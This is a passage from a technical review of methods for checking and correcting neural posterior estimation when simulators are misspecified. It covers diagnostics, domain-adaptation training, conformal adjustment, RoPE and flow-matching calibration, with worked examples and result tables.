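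*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* uses a diagnostic better suited to large weights. It fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and estimates the shape k̂, which measures how heavy their tail is. When k̂ is above 0.7, the number of draws needed for a reliable answer quickly becomes impractical. The true shape for N(2, 1/8) is 0.75, just over this limit.

The workflow starts with the distance test on summaries described earlier, reweights the data sets that fail it, and runs MCMC on those where k̂ is above 0.7. In one experiment, the test data came from a prior twice as wide as the training prior. Of 1,000 data sets, 523 passed the distance test, reweighting repaired 357, and MCMC converged for 87, which left 33 unresolved. For 15,000 real participants in a psychological test, the workflow took 11 hours, while running MCMC on all of them would have taken an estimated 193 hours. Data sets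 that pass the distance test skip the other two steps, although a small distance does not guarantee a good posterior. If the likelihood takes little compute to evaluate, it is safer to calculate weights for every data set.

The most straightforward check is to compare the network with a slower sampler, but the sampler needs checking too. MCMC can miss a peak, and Säilynoja and colleagues note that its standard convergence diagnostic can fail to detect bias. Without a computable likelihood, the user can run ABC near x_o. Deistler and colleagues explain that a loose tolerance makes ABC's posterior inaccurate, but tightening it leaves very few accepted simulations. Weights from a learned likelihood or ratio also carry a risk. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026) used such weights in training in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, and warn that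 errors in them can make the effective sample size collapse.

A user with many real data sets might run the reference sampler on a random subset of, say, 20. Even if the network's posteriors match the sampler's on all 20, they could still be bad for up to 14% of the remaining data sets, at 95% confidence.

All of these comparisons are with the posterior implied by the likelihood as the user coded it. Kofler and colleagues report that the 2022 study handled one factor in the likelihood incorrectly, which probably lowered its efficiencies. If the likelihood contains such a mistake, weighting moves the draws towards the wrong posterior. Even if the code is correct, an efficiency of 100% does not rule out model error.

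### Disagreement within an ensemble

Ensembles need neither a likelihood nor a second type of sampler. The user trains several networks with different random seeds, preferably on separate simulations, and compares their posteriors at x_o. A simple measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the posteriors' centres divided by the posteriors' average width. Computing this ratio on simulated data sets shows what values are normal.

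Suppose the networks in the normal example differ only in how their centres respond to the SD, and that this slope varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.2. On simulated data, their centres typically differ by about 0.14 posterior standard deviations. When the real variance is 5, they typically differ by 2.5, which is a clear warning. But if every network has the same slope of 0.2, their centres agree perfectly and are all wrong by 0.25. Networks can share an error like this because those with the same design and training data tend to extrapolate in similar ways. In the benchmark by Cannon and colleagues, averaging an ensemble did not reliably make it conservative.

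The measure is also noisy for small ensembles. With five networks, the measured standard deviation of the centres will usually be between 0.35 and 1.7 times its true value. Agreement between networks cannot rule out model error, since perfectly trained networks would all return the same model posterior even if the model is wrong.

### Recalibration by simulation

If a check finds that the posteriors are too narrow, an obvious response is to widen them. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, choose the factor by simulation. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate data, fit the approximate posterior to each data set and calculate

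$$z=\frac{\theta-\mu_{\text{post}}}{\sigma_{\text{post}}},$$

where μ_post and σ_post are the posterior's mean and standard deviation. If the posteriors have the right width and no systematic bias, z has standard deviation 1. If its standard deviation is 3, the posterior at the real data should be three times as wide.

In a test on an exact posterior deliberately made three times too narrow, the method gave a widening factor of 3.08, and the widened 95% intervals had 95.1% coverage. For a fast approximation to a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools, the factor was 2.48, although the reference posterior was only about twice as wide as the approximate one. The extra width made up for errors in the approximate posterior's centre that varied between data sets.

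The method assumes that the fitted model generated the real data. When the real data have variance 5, an exact posterior needs no widening on simulated data, so the widening factor is 1 and the interval stays too narrow. For the slightly flawed network, the factor is about 1.01, which barely widens the interval.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues show that calculating the factor near the real observation, by drawing the parameters from the fitted posterior instead of the prior, distorts even an exact posterior. In the example with x = 4, parameters drawn from N(2, 1/2) produce new measurements around 2. Each new posterior combines such a measurement with the original prior, which pulls its centre back to around 1. The parameters then look systematically too high, and the "correction" moves the exact posterior's mean from 2 to 3 and cuts its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. Applying this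 correction to all simulated data sets would reduce the coverage of the 95% interval to 87%.

Posterior SBC avoids the problem because it also uses the fitted posterior as the prior for the second inference. However, it tests the posterior for the combined data, so its results do not directly give a factor for the original posterior.

### Predicting held-out real data

Even when the real parameters are unknown, held-out real measurements can be used to test the posterior. The user fits the posterior to part of the real data, predicts the rest by running the simulator at posterior draws, and counts how often the prediction intervals contain the held-out values. A posterior predictive check instead uses the same data for fitting and testing, so it can be too optimistic, as Säilynoja and colleagues note.

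The table shows the test's results on the normal example, as coverages of 95% intervals over many data sets. The user infers the mean from 100 measurements, then predicts either one further measurement or the average of 100 further ones.

| Fault | Real mean | One further measurement | Average of 100 further ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Real variance 5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
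| Correlated values | 84% | 95% | 84% |
| Network's posterior half the right width | 67% | 95% | 88% |
| Network's centre 0.5 too high | 0.1% | 92% | 6% |
| Instrument reads 0.5 high | 0.1% | 95% | 95% |

Single measurements are a poor test of the posterior because most of the uncertainty in the prediction comes from measurement noise. Even when a network is almost always wrong about the mean, its prediction intervals cover 92% of single measurements. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise, which makes errors in θ easier to detect. However, this test needs more data because each data set supplies only one average. Detecting a drop in coverage from 95% to 84% with 80% power takes about 40 data sets, whereas 20 held-out measurements from a single data set are usually enough to detect a variance of 5.

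Correct predictions do not imply correct intervals for θ. The faulty instrument adds 0.5 to both the held-out measurements and those used for fitting, so the two errors cancel. Holding out a measurement that depends on θ differently, such as a reading from a second instrument without that fault, would help. For the epidemic simulator, a count of recovered patients would test the recovery rate more directly than more case counts from the same reporting system would.

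A failed prediction does not prove that the intervals for θ are wrong either. In the earlier example of two measurements with real variances of 1 and 3 instead of 2 and 2, predictions of the individual measurements have the wrong width, but the interval for their common mean is still correct if it uses only their average. The user would then have to check whether the flaw affects the parameter, which can be done with the next method.

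### Deliberately altered simulators

If the user can describe a suspected error, they can build it into the simulator and measure the damage. The network stays as it is:

1. Choose an error, such as a reporting delay, and a size b for it.
2. Draw θ_i from the prior and simulate a data set x_i that contains the error.
3. Compute the network's credible region R(x_i).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and calculate the coverage.
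5. Do the same for every plausible size b.

Ward and colleagues used altered data in this way to compare methods, but a user can also apply the same calculation to check a single network. The result includes both model error and approximation error, because the user knows the true parameters of the altered data.

The real data can help to choose b. In the normal example, a real SD of 1.41 suggests extra noise with σ = 1. But the high SD could also come from a coding error that inflates only the recorded SD. Extra noise makes the exact interval overconfident, while the coding error does not. The user should test each plausible explanation and, unless other evidence can distinguish them, plan for the one that would make the interval least reliable.

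The user may want the coverage for data like x_o instead of the average over the prior. Drawing θ_i from the fitted posterior would repeat the mistake in recalibration. At x = 4, it would give the exact 95% interval a coverage of only 74%, even with no error in the simulator. The user can validly keep drawing from the prior and count only the simulations whose data resemble x_o. In this example, about 0.6% of unaltered simulations fall within 0.5 of x = 4, so 100,000 runs leave roughly 600. An amortized network can process these quickly, but the runs may take too long if the simulator is slow.

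Altered simulators can also quantify the effect of errors that no test on the data can detect. In the normal example, an instrument that reads 0.05 too high reduces the coverage of the exact 95% interval to 92%, and one that reads 0.1 too high reduces it to 83%. The user cannot determine the offset from the measurements, so if 92% coverage is acceptable, they need independent evidence that the offset is no larger than 0.05.

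## Training on unlabelled real data to close the gap

Users can also train the network on real observations whose parameters are unknown. Most such methods add a discrepancy between real and simulated data to the NPE loss, so that the network learns to rely on features the two share. This reduces extrapolation and therefore approximation error. Whether it also improves coverage of the real parameter depends on which features the network stops using.

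### Penalising summaries that the simulator cannot match

Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, train the summary network h and the inference network q together on

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid h(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big[h(x),\,h(x_o)\big].$$

The first term rewards summaries that are informative about θ, and the second penalises summaries that put the real data set x_o outside the simulated range. Schmitt and colleagues' loss also contains an MMD, but it compares simulated summaries with a fixed Gaussian and uses no real data.

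The weight λ sets the trade-off between information and robustness. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary NPE. If λ is very large, the summary network does best by returning the same summary for every data set, which makes the MMD zero and the posterior equal to the prior. At λ = 1,000, Huang and colleagues got a posterior almost identical to the prior. With a single real data set, the penalty is zero only for constant summaries, so it removes some information even when the simulator is correct.

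The method was tested on a model of population growth and a random process that drifts towards a mean. Part of the observed data was replaced with output from a different parameter setting. The table gives the root-mean-square distance of posterior draws from the true parameters, averaged over 100 runs.

| Model | Contamination | NPE | RNPE | Robust summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth | none | 2.16 | 3.27 | 2.18 |
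| Population growth | 10% | 7.86 | 5.51 | 2.19 |
| Population growth | 20% | 11.2 | 7.14 | 4.66 |
| Drifting process | none | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Drifting process | 10% | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Drifting process | 20% | 2.59 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

These are large improvements, but Huang and colleagues chose λ using an extra data set simulated at the true parameters, which a real user would not have. They also did not measure coverage. In practice, they suggest choosing λ with additional data, when available, or by checking how well the posterior predicts the observations. A λ chosen by predictive fit may still give overconfident intervals, because such checks are insensitive to the posterior's width. On 100 radio measurements, the MMD between predicted and real data was 0.11 for NPE, 0.09 for RNPE and 0.03 for robust summaries, although no method reproduced the several peaks in the real signal.

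The method also gives up amortization. The observation x_o is part of the loss, so every new data set requires new training.

### Why matching summaries does not ensure coverage

After successful training, the network's output approximates p(θ|h(x)), which is calibrated on simulated data however much the summary discards. SBC therefore cannot help to choose λ. On real data, this posterior is calibrated if

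$$p^*(h\mid\theta)\,p^*(\theta)=p(h\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

where p* again describes the real parameters and data. The MMD compares only the overall distributions of h, which can agree even if this equation fails.

Suppose the prior for the mean in the normal example is N(0, 1), but the real means follow N(3, 1). The simulated sample means m are then centred on 0 and the real ones on 3. A summary network can give both the same distribution of summaries by returning |m − 1.5|, because the two distributions of m are mirror images about 1.5. This loses little information about simulated data, most of which have m below 1.5. But a real data set with m = 3 gets the same summary as a simulated one with m = 0. Means near 0 are much more probable under the prior, so the posterior puts about 99% of its probability near 0 when the real mean is near 3.

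At λ = 1, the folded summary |m − 1.5| also has a lower total training loss than m, even though it gives the wrong answer. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, it raises the average NPE loss by about 0.17 but lowers the squared MMD by about 0.90.

### Where alignment helps and where it harms

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of training unsupervised domain adaptation. In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) tested it with many real data sets at once, which keeps the network amortized. They compared the MMD penalty with an adversarial version that trains a classifier to distinguish real summaries from simulated ones and trains the summary network to make the classifier fail.

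Their first task was to estimate the two means of a normal distribution from 100 observations, using four learned summaries. When they replaced some observations with fixed atypical points, both versions had much lower error and calibration error than ordinary NPE. Both versions also did better than the exact model posterior, which treats the atypical points as ordinary observations. When the prior was wrong, both versions had larger errors and worse calibration than ordinary NPE.

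When the real observations were noisier than the simulated ones, the MMD version gave slightly more accurate estimates than NPE but had a high calibration error, plausibly because alignment removes the summaries that respond to the extra noise. This would improve the posterior's centre but leave its width as the simulator implies.

The second task was to recover a 256-pixel image of a digit from a blurred version. "Real" images came from a different collection of digits, had more blur, or had corrupted pixels. The table gives the error of the recovered images, scaled by the range of the true values. "Noisy NPE" is Ward and colleagues' method of adding errors to the training data.

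| Training | Different digits (wrong prior) | More blur | 10% of pixels black or white | Two rows black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPE | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Noisy NPE | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
| Adversarial, λ = 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.110 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| MMD, λ = 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| MMD, λ = 0.1 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.253 | 0.175 |
| MMD, λ = 1 | 0.393 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

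Alignment helped with blur and corrupted pixels when λ was suitable, but the best λ for the MMD version differed between tasks. At λ = 0.1, the MMD version almost halved the error for black rows but almost doubled it for extra blur. At λ = 1, the MMD fell to zero in every column because the summaries had become uninformative. The adversarial version was less sensitive to λ here, but it was unstable in the first task.

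According to Elsemüller and colleagues, alignment does harm under a wrong prior because it discards evidence. If the real parameters are unlikely under the prior, the data have to outweigh it, but alignment removes the part of the data that conflicts with the simulations. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method was robust to a wrong prior, but they had tested it on a single observed data set, and Elsemüller and colleagues could not reproduce the result in their broader test.

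With the wrong prior and λ = 0.1, the MMD version had a higher error than NPE on real images (0.322 compared with 0.252). But its error on simulated images was lower (0.065 compared with 0.076), and it cut the distance between real and simulated summaries from 0.249 to 0.013, so a user who looked only at those two results would have chosen the worse network.

Elsemüller and colleagues recommend first checking whether the summaries have moved closer together, and then whether the aligned network predicts the real data better than ordinary NPE does. The second check would have caught this failure, because the prediction error rose from 0.081 to 0.141. In the normal task, however, the predictive check detected failures caused by a wrong prior but hardly responded to flaws in the likelihood.

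### Self-consistency keeps the original target

Mishra and colleagues use real data without making them resemble simulations. They add the variance V from the self-consistency identity, computed at each real observation x*, to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid h(x))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x^*}\big[V(x^*)\big].$$

If the likelihood is known, the model posterior minimises both terms. Changing λ therefore mainly affects how stable training is, and does not trade information for robustness. Mishra and colleagues usually set λ to 1, but raised it gradually from 0 in a high-dimensional task.

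Adding 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 made the posterior almost exact in the ten-dimensional normal problem where ordinary NPE's posterior shrank to almost zero width. This held even for data well beyond 3. Just four unlabelled observations clearly improved the posterior. The method also stayed accurate with a wrong prior in two dimensions, where both alignment methods and noisy NPE failed.

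A second test used yearly air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. The model has five parameters per country, and the networks trained on 1,024 simulations plus real data from 4, 8 or all 15 countries. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the network's posterior and the MCMC posterior.

| Parameter | NPE | 4 countries | 8 countries | 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
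| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of previous year's change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Log noise level | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The averages cover all 15 countries, so the last column measures accuracy on data that the network saw in training. Training on four countries hardly improved the posterior for the noise level. A user should therefore include the data sets of interest in training where possible, and not assume that training on a few will correct the estimates for the rest.

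The gain depended on the real data. In a separate comparison with 40,960 simulations, Mishra and colleagues computed the self-consistency term on simulated data instead, and the distance for the noise level was 0.459, compared with 0.016 on real data.

The main practical restriction is that the method needs a likelihood. When Mishra and colleagues had to learn the likelihood with a second network, the method still improved on NPE, but the posterior's width was biased in the opposite direction from NPE's. Even with a known likelihood, the method removes only approximation error. In the normal example with real variance 5, perfect training would raise the slightly flawed network's coverage from 39% to only 62%, the coverage of the exact posterior.

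### Adjusting the summary and leaving the network alone

The minimum-distance summaries of Khoo and colleagues need no real data in training. The method reuses the second model from their test, which predicts the distribution of individual observations from a summary s. For a real data set, an optimiser then looks for the summary whose predicted distribution P_s is closest to the observed one, P̂:

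$$s^*=\arg\min_s\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P_s,\hat P\big).$$

The unchanged NPE network receives s* in place of the original summary. Khoo and colleagues speed up the search by approximating the kernel with a fixed set of random features, so the second model only has to predict the averages of these features. The method stays amortised, apart from a short optimisation for each data set.

The normal example shows how this affects coverage. The sample mean is the only summary, the prior is wide, the kernel width is 1, and both models are assumed to have learned their targets perfectly. The table compares the resulting 95% intervals with those of the model posterior, which is the target of self-consistency training.

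| Real data | Model posterior | Minimum-distance summary |
|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 95% | 93% |
| 10 of 100 values replaced by values 8 above the mean | 0% | 91% |
| Variance 5 | 62% | about 40% |

The outliers move the sample mean by 0.8, but they have almost no effect on s* because a Gaussian kernel treats them as completely dissimilar to the other values. The adjusted summary is a little less precise than an ordinary mean of clean data, and the network does not account for this, so coverage stays slightly below 95%. With variance 5, the kernel discounts many informative values, which makes s* less precise than the sample mean. A wider kernel would reduce this loss but give outliers more influence.

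Khoo and colleagues prove that a small amount of contamination changes the posterior only in proportion to that amount. They measured posterior and predictive error under contamination of up to 50%. The method improved on ordinary NPE for two time-series models and for microscope images of molecules, but its performance on the bivariate normal task could degrade under severe contamination. It did worse than noisy NPE on epidemics with delayed weekend reports.

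### Translating real data into simulated data

Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, try to prevent alignment from discarding information about θ. Their method, SPIN, trains two translators: one makes simulated data look real, and the other makes real data look simulated. Training sends a simulated data set x through both and compares the result with the parameter that produced x:

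$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}=\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)}\big[-\log q\big(\theta\mid G_{rs}(G_{sr}(x))\big)\big].$$

Here G_sr translates simulated data into the real domain, and G_rs translates back. The loss rises if the round trip erases information about θ. Other terms make translated data resemble the target domain and each round trip return roughly the original data. For inference, the user passes the real observation through G_rs and then through the posterior network.

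Jang and colleagues tested SPIN on two synthetic tasks and on two laboratory devices whose settings they knew but used only for evaluation. They report the signed area between the coverage curve and the diagonal, which is the average shortfall in coverage over all levels. The table gives this average in percentage points. Positive values mean overconfidence, and a value of 50 would mean that the regions never contain the true parameter.

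| Task | NPE | MMD | Adversarial | SPIN without L_info | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with delayed reports | −3.2 | −3.3 | −4.8 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Pendulum with unmodelled friction | 26.5 | 22.0 | 18.5 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Wind tunnel | 41.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 34.4 | 28.0 |
| Light tunnel | 32.6 | 24.6 | 21.1 | 18.7 | 16.3 |

All four methods that used unlabelled data reduced overconfidence in the last three tasks, and SPIN reduced it most. In the wind tunnel, SPIN's point estimates were about as accurate as those of MMD alignment (errors of 4.10 and 4.11), but the average log density at the true setting rose from −26 to −10. SPIN's coverage there was still 28 points too low on average, so a user who trusted its intervals would be badly misled, although less often than with the other methods.

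In the epidemic task, NPE was already slightly conservative, so there was little room for improvement. Jang and colleagues also found that very small sets of real data could make the translation less reliable, especially in the light tunnel task.

The information loss uses only simulated pairs, so it does not measure whether the translators preserve the real relation between θ and the data. In the earlier example, x = θ + e in the simulator and x = 0.5θ + e in reality, but x has the same distribution in both. Translators that change nothing would therefore match the distributions perfectly, make perfect round trips and lose no information, yet the 95% intervals would still cover θ only 83% of the time. An MMD or adversarial penalty would also have no mismatch to reduce, and self-consistency would reproduce the same model posterior.

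### How alignment hides a bad simulator

Alignment trains the summary network to remove the very difference that a test on learned summaries relies on. The table shows the effect in the normal example when the real variance is 5. The first network is the slightly flawed one from earlier, the second has learned to ignore the SD, and the third has learned to ignore everything.

| Summaries after training | Coverage of 95% interval | Chance that the summary test gives an alarm |
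|---|---|---|
| Mean and SD | 39% | over 99% |
| Mean only | 62% | 5% |
| A constant | 95%, but the posterior is the prior | 0% |

Alignment improves coverage by dropping the SD, but this also removes the only warning that the remaining intervals are overconfident. The simulator is as wrong as before, and passing a check on the aligned summaries is not evidence that it is right. A low MMD alone is not evidence either, because with a fixed kernel width the network can lower it by shrinking all its summaries towards one point.

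Testing on real data the network has not seen keeps it from passing by overfitting, but does not restore the lost features. A failed test after alignment is still informative. In the normal task of Elsemüller and colleagues, a large remaining distance reliably indicated that alignment had failed, and the posteriors were poor in those cases.

The same problem affects a test on data that SPIN has translated, because the translator is meant to make them look simulated. Minimum-distance summaries retain more evidence of misspecification. The adjusted summary may look ordinary, but the smallest achievable MMD stays high if no summary can explain the observations, so users should report that MMD with the posterior. Self-consistency training does not push real summaries towards simulated ones, but it changes the summary network, so a test fixed before training is still safer.

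The detector should therefore be a separate network that never trains on real data, or a set of hand-made summaries. Huang and colleagues tested detection on summaries from ordinary NPE and found that both MMD and a density estimate could recognise contaminated data. They suggest using their robust training once a test has detected misspecification. In practice, the order would be:

1. Train the detector on simulations only, with more summaries than the inference needs, and freeze it.
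2. Set aside part of the real data, and test the rest before any alignment.
3. If the test fails, find out which features differ and whether the prior could be responsible.
4. Use alignment if the mismatch comes from contamination or noise that the network should ignore. If the prior is wrong, correct it and retrain, or use self-consistency if the likelihood is available.
5. Compare the aligned network with ordinary NPE on the data set aside, using predictions of the raw observations.

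The frozen detector will give the same result before and after alignment, because alignment changes the estimator and not the simulator. If the first test passes, ordinary NPE is usually the better choice, since alignment can then discard information without correcting a known error.

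## Measuring and correcting coverage after a failed check

A failed check shows that the intervals may be wrong, but usually not by how much. A user with labelled real data can measure the shortfall in coverage and correct it. Without labels, every correction depends on an assumption about how the simulator differs from reality. The corrected intervals must also be narrow enough to be useful.

### Counting hits on labelled data

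Suppose someone has independently measured the true parameter for 50 real data sets, and the network's 90% interval contains it in 38 of them. The estimated coverage is 38/50, or 76%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from about 63% to 86%. A calibrated network's intervals would contain the true parameter in 38 or fewer of the 50 data sets only 0.3% of the time, so this network is almost certainly overconfident, but 50 data sets are too few to measure precisely by how much. Measuring a coverage near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140.

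Errors in the labels can produce the same result. If the labels have a measurement error as large as the posterior's standard deviation, even a perfectly calibrated network will show only about 76% coverage. The labels should therefore be much more precise than the posterior. Otherwise, the user should add the variance of the label error to the posterior variance before computing coverage.

The individual errors help in choosing a remedy. If they scatter evenly around zero, the posterior is in the right place but too narrow. For Gaussian errors, 76% coverage means the interval should be 1.4 times as wide, and coverage from 63% to 86% corresponds to factors from about 1.8 down to 1.1. If nearly all the errors have the same sign, the posterior is in the wrong place, and shifting it sacrifices much less precision than widening it.

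### Conformal adjustment

Conformal prediction turns labelled errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage. For one parameter, it works as follows:

1. For each of n labelled data sets, compute the score |θ − μ|/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's posterior.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, q, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.
3. For a new data set, report the interval μ ± qσ.

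With 50 labels and a 90% interval, q is the 46th smallest score. The interval covers the new parameter with probability at least 1−α if the labelled pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores. This coverage guarantee holds even if the network or the simulator is wrong.

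The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labels as well as over new data sets. With 50 labels, the average coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%. For a particular set of 50 labels, the coverage of future intervals will usually be between 81% and 97%. A 90% interval needs at least nine labels and a 95% interval at least 19, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) object in *MA-SBI* that conformal methods correct coverage but not the posterior's bias. This is true of the score above, which ignores the sign of the error. A user can instead use signed errors to set the lower and upper limits separately, which takes at least 39 labels for a 95% interval. The table compares the two conformal intervals in the normal example, with 100 measurements per data set and enough labels to make q exact. Both have 95% coverage in every row.

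| Fault in the real data | Coverage of model posterior's 95% interval (width 0.39) | Conformal width, unsigned errors | Conformal width, signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 5 | 62% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Instrument reads 0.5 high | 0.1% | 1.33 | 0.39 |
| Instrument reads 0.5 high in half of the data sets | 48% | 1.26 | 0.83 |

Signed errors remove a constant bias at no cost in width, but they cannot correct a bias that comes and goes unpredictably.

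Coverage can also be correct on average but differ between groups. If half of the data sets have variance 1 and half have variance 5, the conformal interval is μ ± 0.37. It covers the real mean more than 99% of the time in the first group but only 90% in the second.

Exchangeability often fails in practice because people measure true parameters where it is easiest. If all the labels come from a laboratory with variance 1, the adjustment changes nothing, and coverage in a laboratory with variance 5 stays at 62%. Weighted versions of the method can correct for a known difference in the distribution of the data, but only if the labelled data overlap with the new data and both relate to θ in the same way. The data in this example don't overlap, because no labelled data set has a standard deviation near 2.2.

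### RoPE

Conformal adjustment uses the labels only to set the size and position of the interval. Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration*, also use them to learn how real data correspond to simulated data. Their method, robust posterior estimation (RoPE), needs a small labelled set and a batch of unlabelled real data:

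1. Train an ordinary NPE network on simulations.
2. Fine-tune a copy of its summary network on the labelled data, so that the summary of each real data set is close to the average summary of simulations at the same θ.
3. Run new simulations with parameters from the prior.
4. Pair the unlabelled real data with these simulations by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of points. The cost C_ij is the squared distance between the summaries of real data set i and simulation j.
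5. For each real data set, average the NPE posteriors of the simulations paired with it.

The pairing is soft, so each real data set can have several partners. If there are n real data sets, each spreads a total weight of 1/n over the simulations. The weights P_ij minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}+\rho\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{weight on each simulation}\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

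The first term favours close partners, the second spreads the weight over more of them, and the third encourages equal use of all simulations.

The γ term explains why RoPE can drift towards the prior. Without the ρ term, each simulation's share is proportional to exp(−C_ij/γ). Two simulations with costs 0 and 1 get shares of 88% and 12% at γ = 0.5, but 55% and 45% at γ = 5. If γ is very large, every simulation gets nearly the same share, so the result is close to the average posterior over all simulations, which is the prior.

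The drift can be large even at the default γ = 0.5. Suppose one summary, scaled to have standard deviation 1, determines θ almost exactly. With unlimited data and equal use of all simulations, RoPE's posterior still has 47% of the prior's standard deviation. In the normal example, the prior's standard deviation is 5, so the 95% interval would be about ±4.6, although ±0.44 is enough for 95% coverage even at variance 5. Users should therefore check the width of RoPE's intervals as well as their coverage.

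In return, RoPE can correct errors that no comparison of unlabelled data can reveal. In the earlier example with a N(0, 1) prior, the simulator produces x = θ + e. The real data follow either x = 0.5θ + e or x = −θ + e, and in both cases x has the same distribution as in the simulator. The table gives RoPE's 95% intervals for unlimited data when x is the only summary and RoPE uses all simulations equally.

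| γ | x = 0.5θ + e: interval | Coverage | x = −θ + e: interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | ±1.39 | 83% | ±1.39 | 95% |
| 0.5 | ±1.63 | 91% | ±1.53 | 97% |
| 1.5 | ±1.83 | 95% | ±1.71 | 98% |
| very large (prior) | ±1.96 | 95% | ±1.96 | 95% |

When γ is near zero, the pairing depends only on the order of the summaries. If the simulator gives the relation between parameter and data the wrong sign, fine-tuning reverses that order and fully corrects the posterior. If the true relation is weaker than the simulated one, the order stays the same, so the labels have no effect through the pairing and only a larger γ restores coverage. At γ = 1.5, RoPE returns the exact posterior for x = 0.5θ + e. The best γ depends on how the simulator is misspecified, so the user needs labels held out from fine-tuning to choose it.

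Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on six tasks, including the wind and light tunnels, with 2,000 labelled test cases each and γ fixed at 0.5. RoPE was the only method that was consistently calibrated or slightly conservative, and its posteriors were much narrower than the prior even with the smallest labelled sets. They measured coverage for each parameter separately, so the results do not test joint regions. As the number of labels grew, two simpler methods matched or beat RoPE's accuracy on most tasks, but both tended to remain overconfident. One was a small network trained on the labelled data alone, and the other was NPE trained on simulated and real pairs together.

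Fine-tuning without the pairing did poorly on every task except the epidemic one. The pairing alone matched the full method on the cancer, blood-flow and wind-tunnel tasks. Wehenkel and colleagues therefore recommend trying the pairing alone first and using labels to evaluate it before using any for fine-tuning.

RoPE assumes that, once the simulated partner is known, the real data contain no further information about θ. If the pairing must use all simulations equally, the posteriors average to the prior over the whole batch, even if the prior is wrong. Lowering ρ lets the pairing leave out simulations that resemble no real data. RoPE also needs the whole batch at once. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) removes this restriction by training a version for new observations.

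### Flow-matching correction

Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, correct the posterior without RoPE's assumption about the simulated partner. Flow matching trains a network to move draws gradually from one distribution to another. The network learns a velocity u by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|u(t,\theta_t,y)-(\theta_1-\theta_0)\big\|^2,\qquad \theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1 ,$$

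where y is a labelled real data set, θ₁ its true parameter, θ₀ a draw from the starting distribution and t a random time between 0 and 1. After training, following the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 turns starting draws into draws from the corrected posterior.

Ruhlmann and colleagues start the flow near the answer, because starting from pure noise would require many labels. A separate flow turns the real data set into a similar simulated one, from which the ordinary NPE network produces the starting point θ₀. The two flows train together on the labelled data.

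They compared the method with RoPE and NPE on a Gaussian task, a pendulum with unmodelled friction, and the two tunnels, using 10, 50, 200 or 1,000 labels. In their accuracy results, "NPE" means a network trained only on the labels, but in their rank results it means the usual network trained only on simulations.

| Comparison | NPE | RoPE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | poor on the pendulum and light tunnel, even with 1,000 labels | generally worse than flow matching | best overall, especially on the tunnels with few labels |
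| Ranks, Gaussian task | far from uniform | closest to uniform with few labels, little gain from more | satisfactory with few labels, close to uniform with 1,000 |
| Ranks, wind tunnel | not uniform | not uniform | not uniform, even with 1,000 labels |

Ruhlmann and colleagues attribute RoPE's good ranks on the Gaussian task to its pull towards the prior, which has uniform ranks by construction. For the wind tunnel, they suggest that the task may be too hard or the test of 1,000 labelled cases too small. A larger test would measure the deviation more precisely but would not remove it if it is real. Users of this method should therefore hold back some labels for a conformal adjustment.

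The second flow, which corrects θ, matters most when RoPE's assumption fails. In one experiment, a number α controlled how much information the real data carried about θ beyond their simulated partner. A classifier tried to distinguish the method's output from the truth, so 50% accuracy is ideal. Removing the second flow and keeping only the data flow raised the classifier's accuracy from 58% to 61% at α = 0, and from 77% to 86% at α = 2.

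When the prior was wrong, flow matching improved with more labels, but RoPE did not. Flow matching took longer to train than RoPE, up to about six minutes, but it processed 5,000 observations in at most 11 seconds, while RoPE took at least 54 seconds.

### Error models without labels

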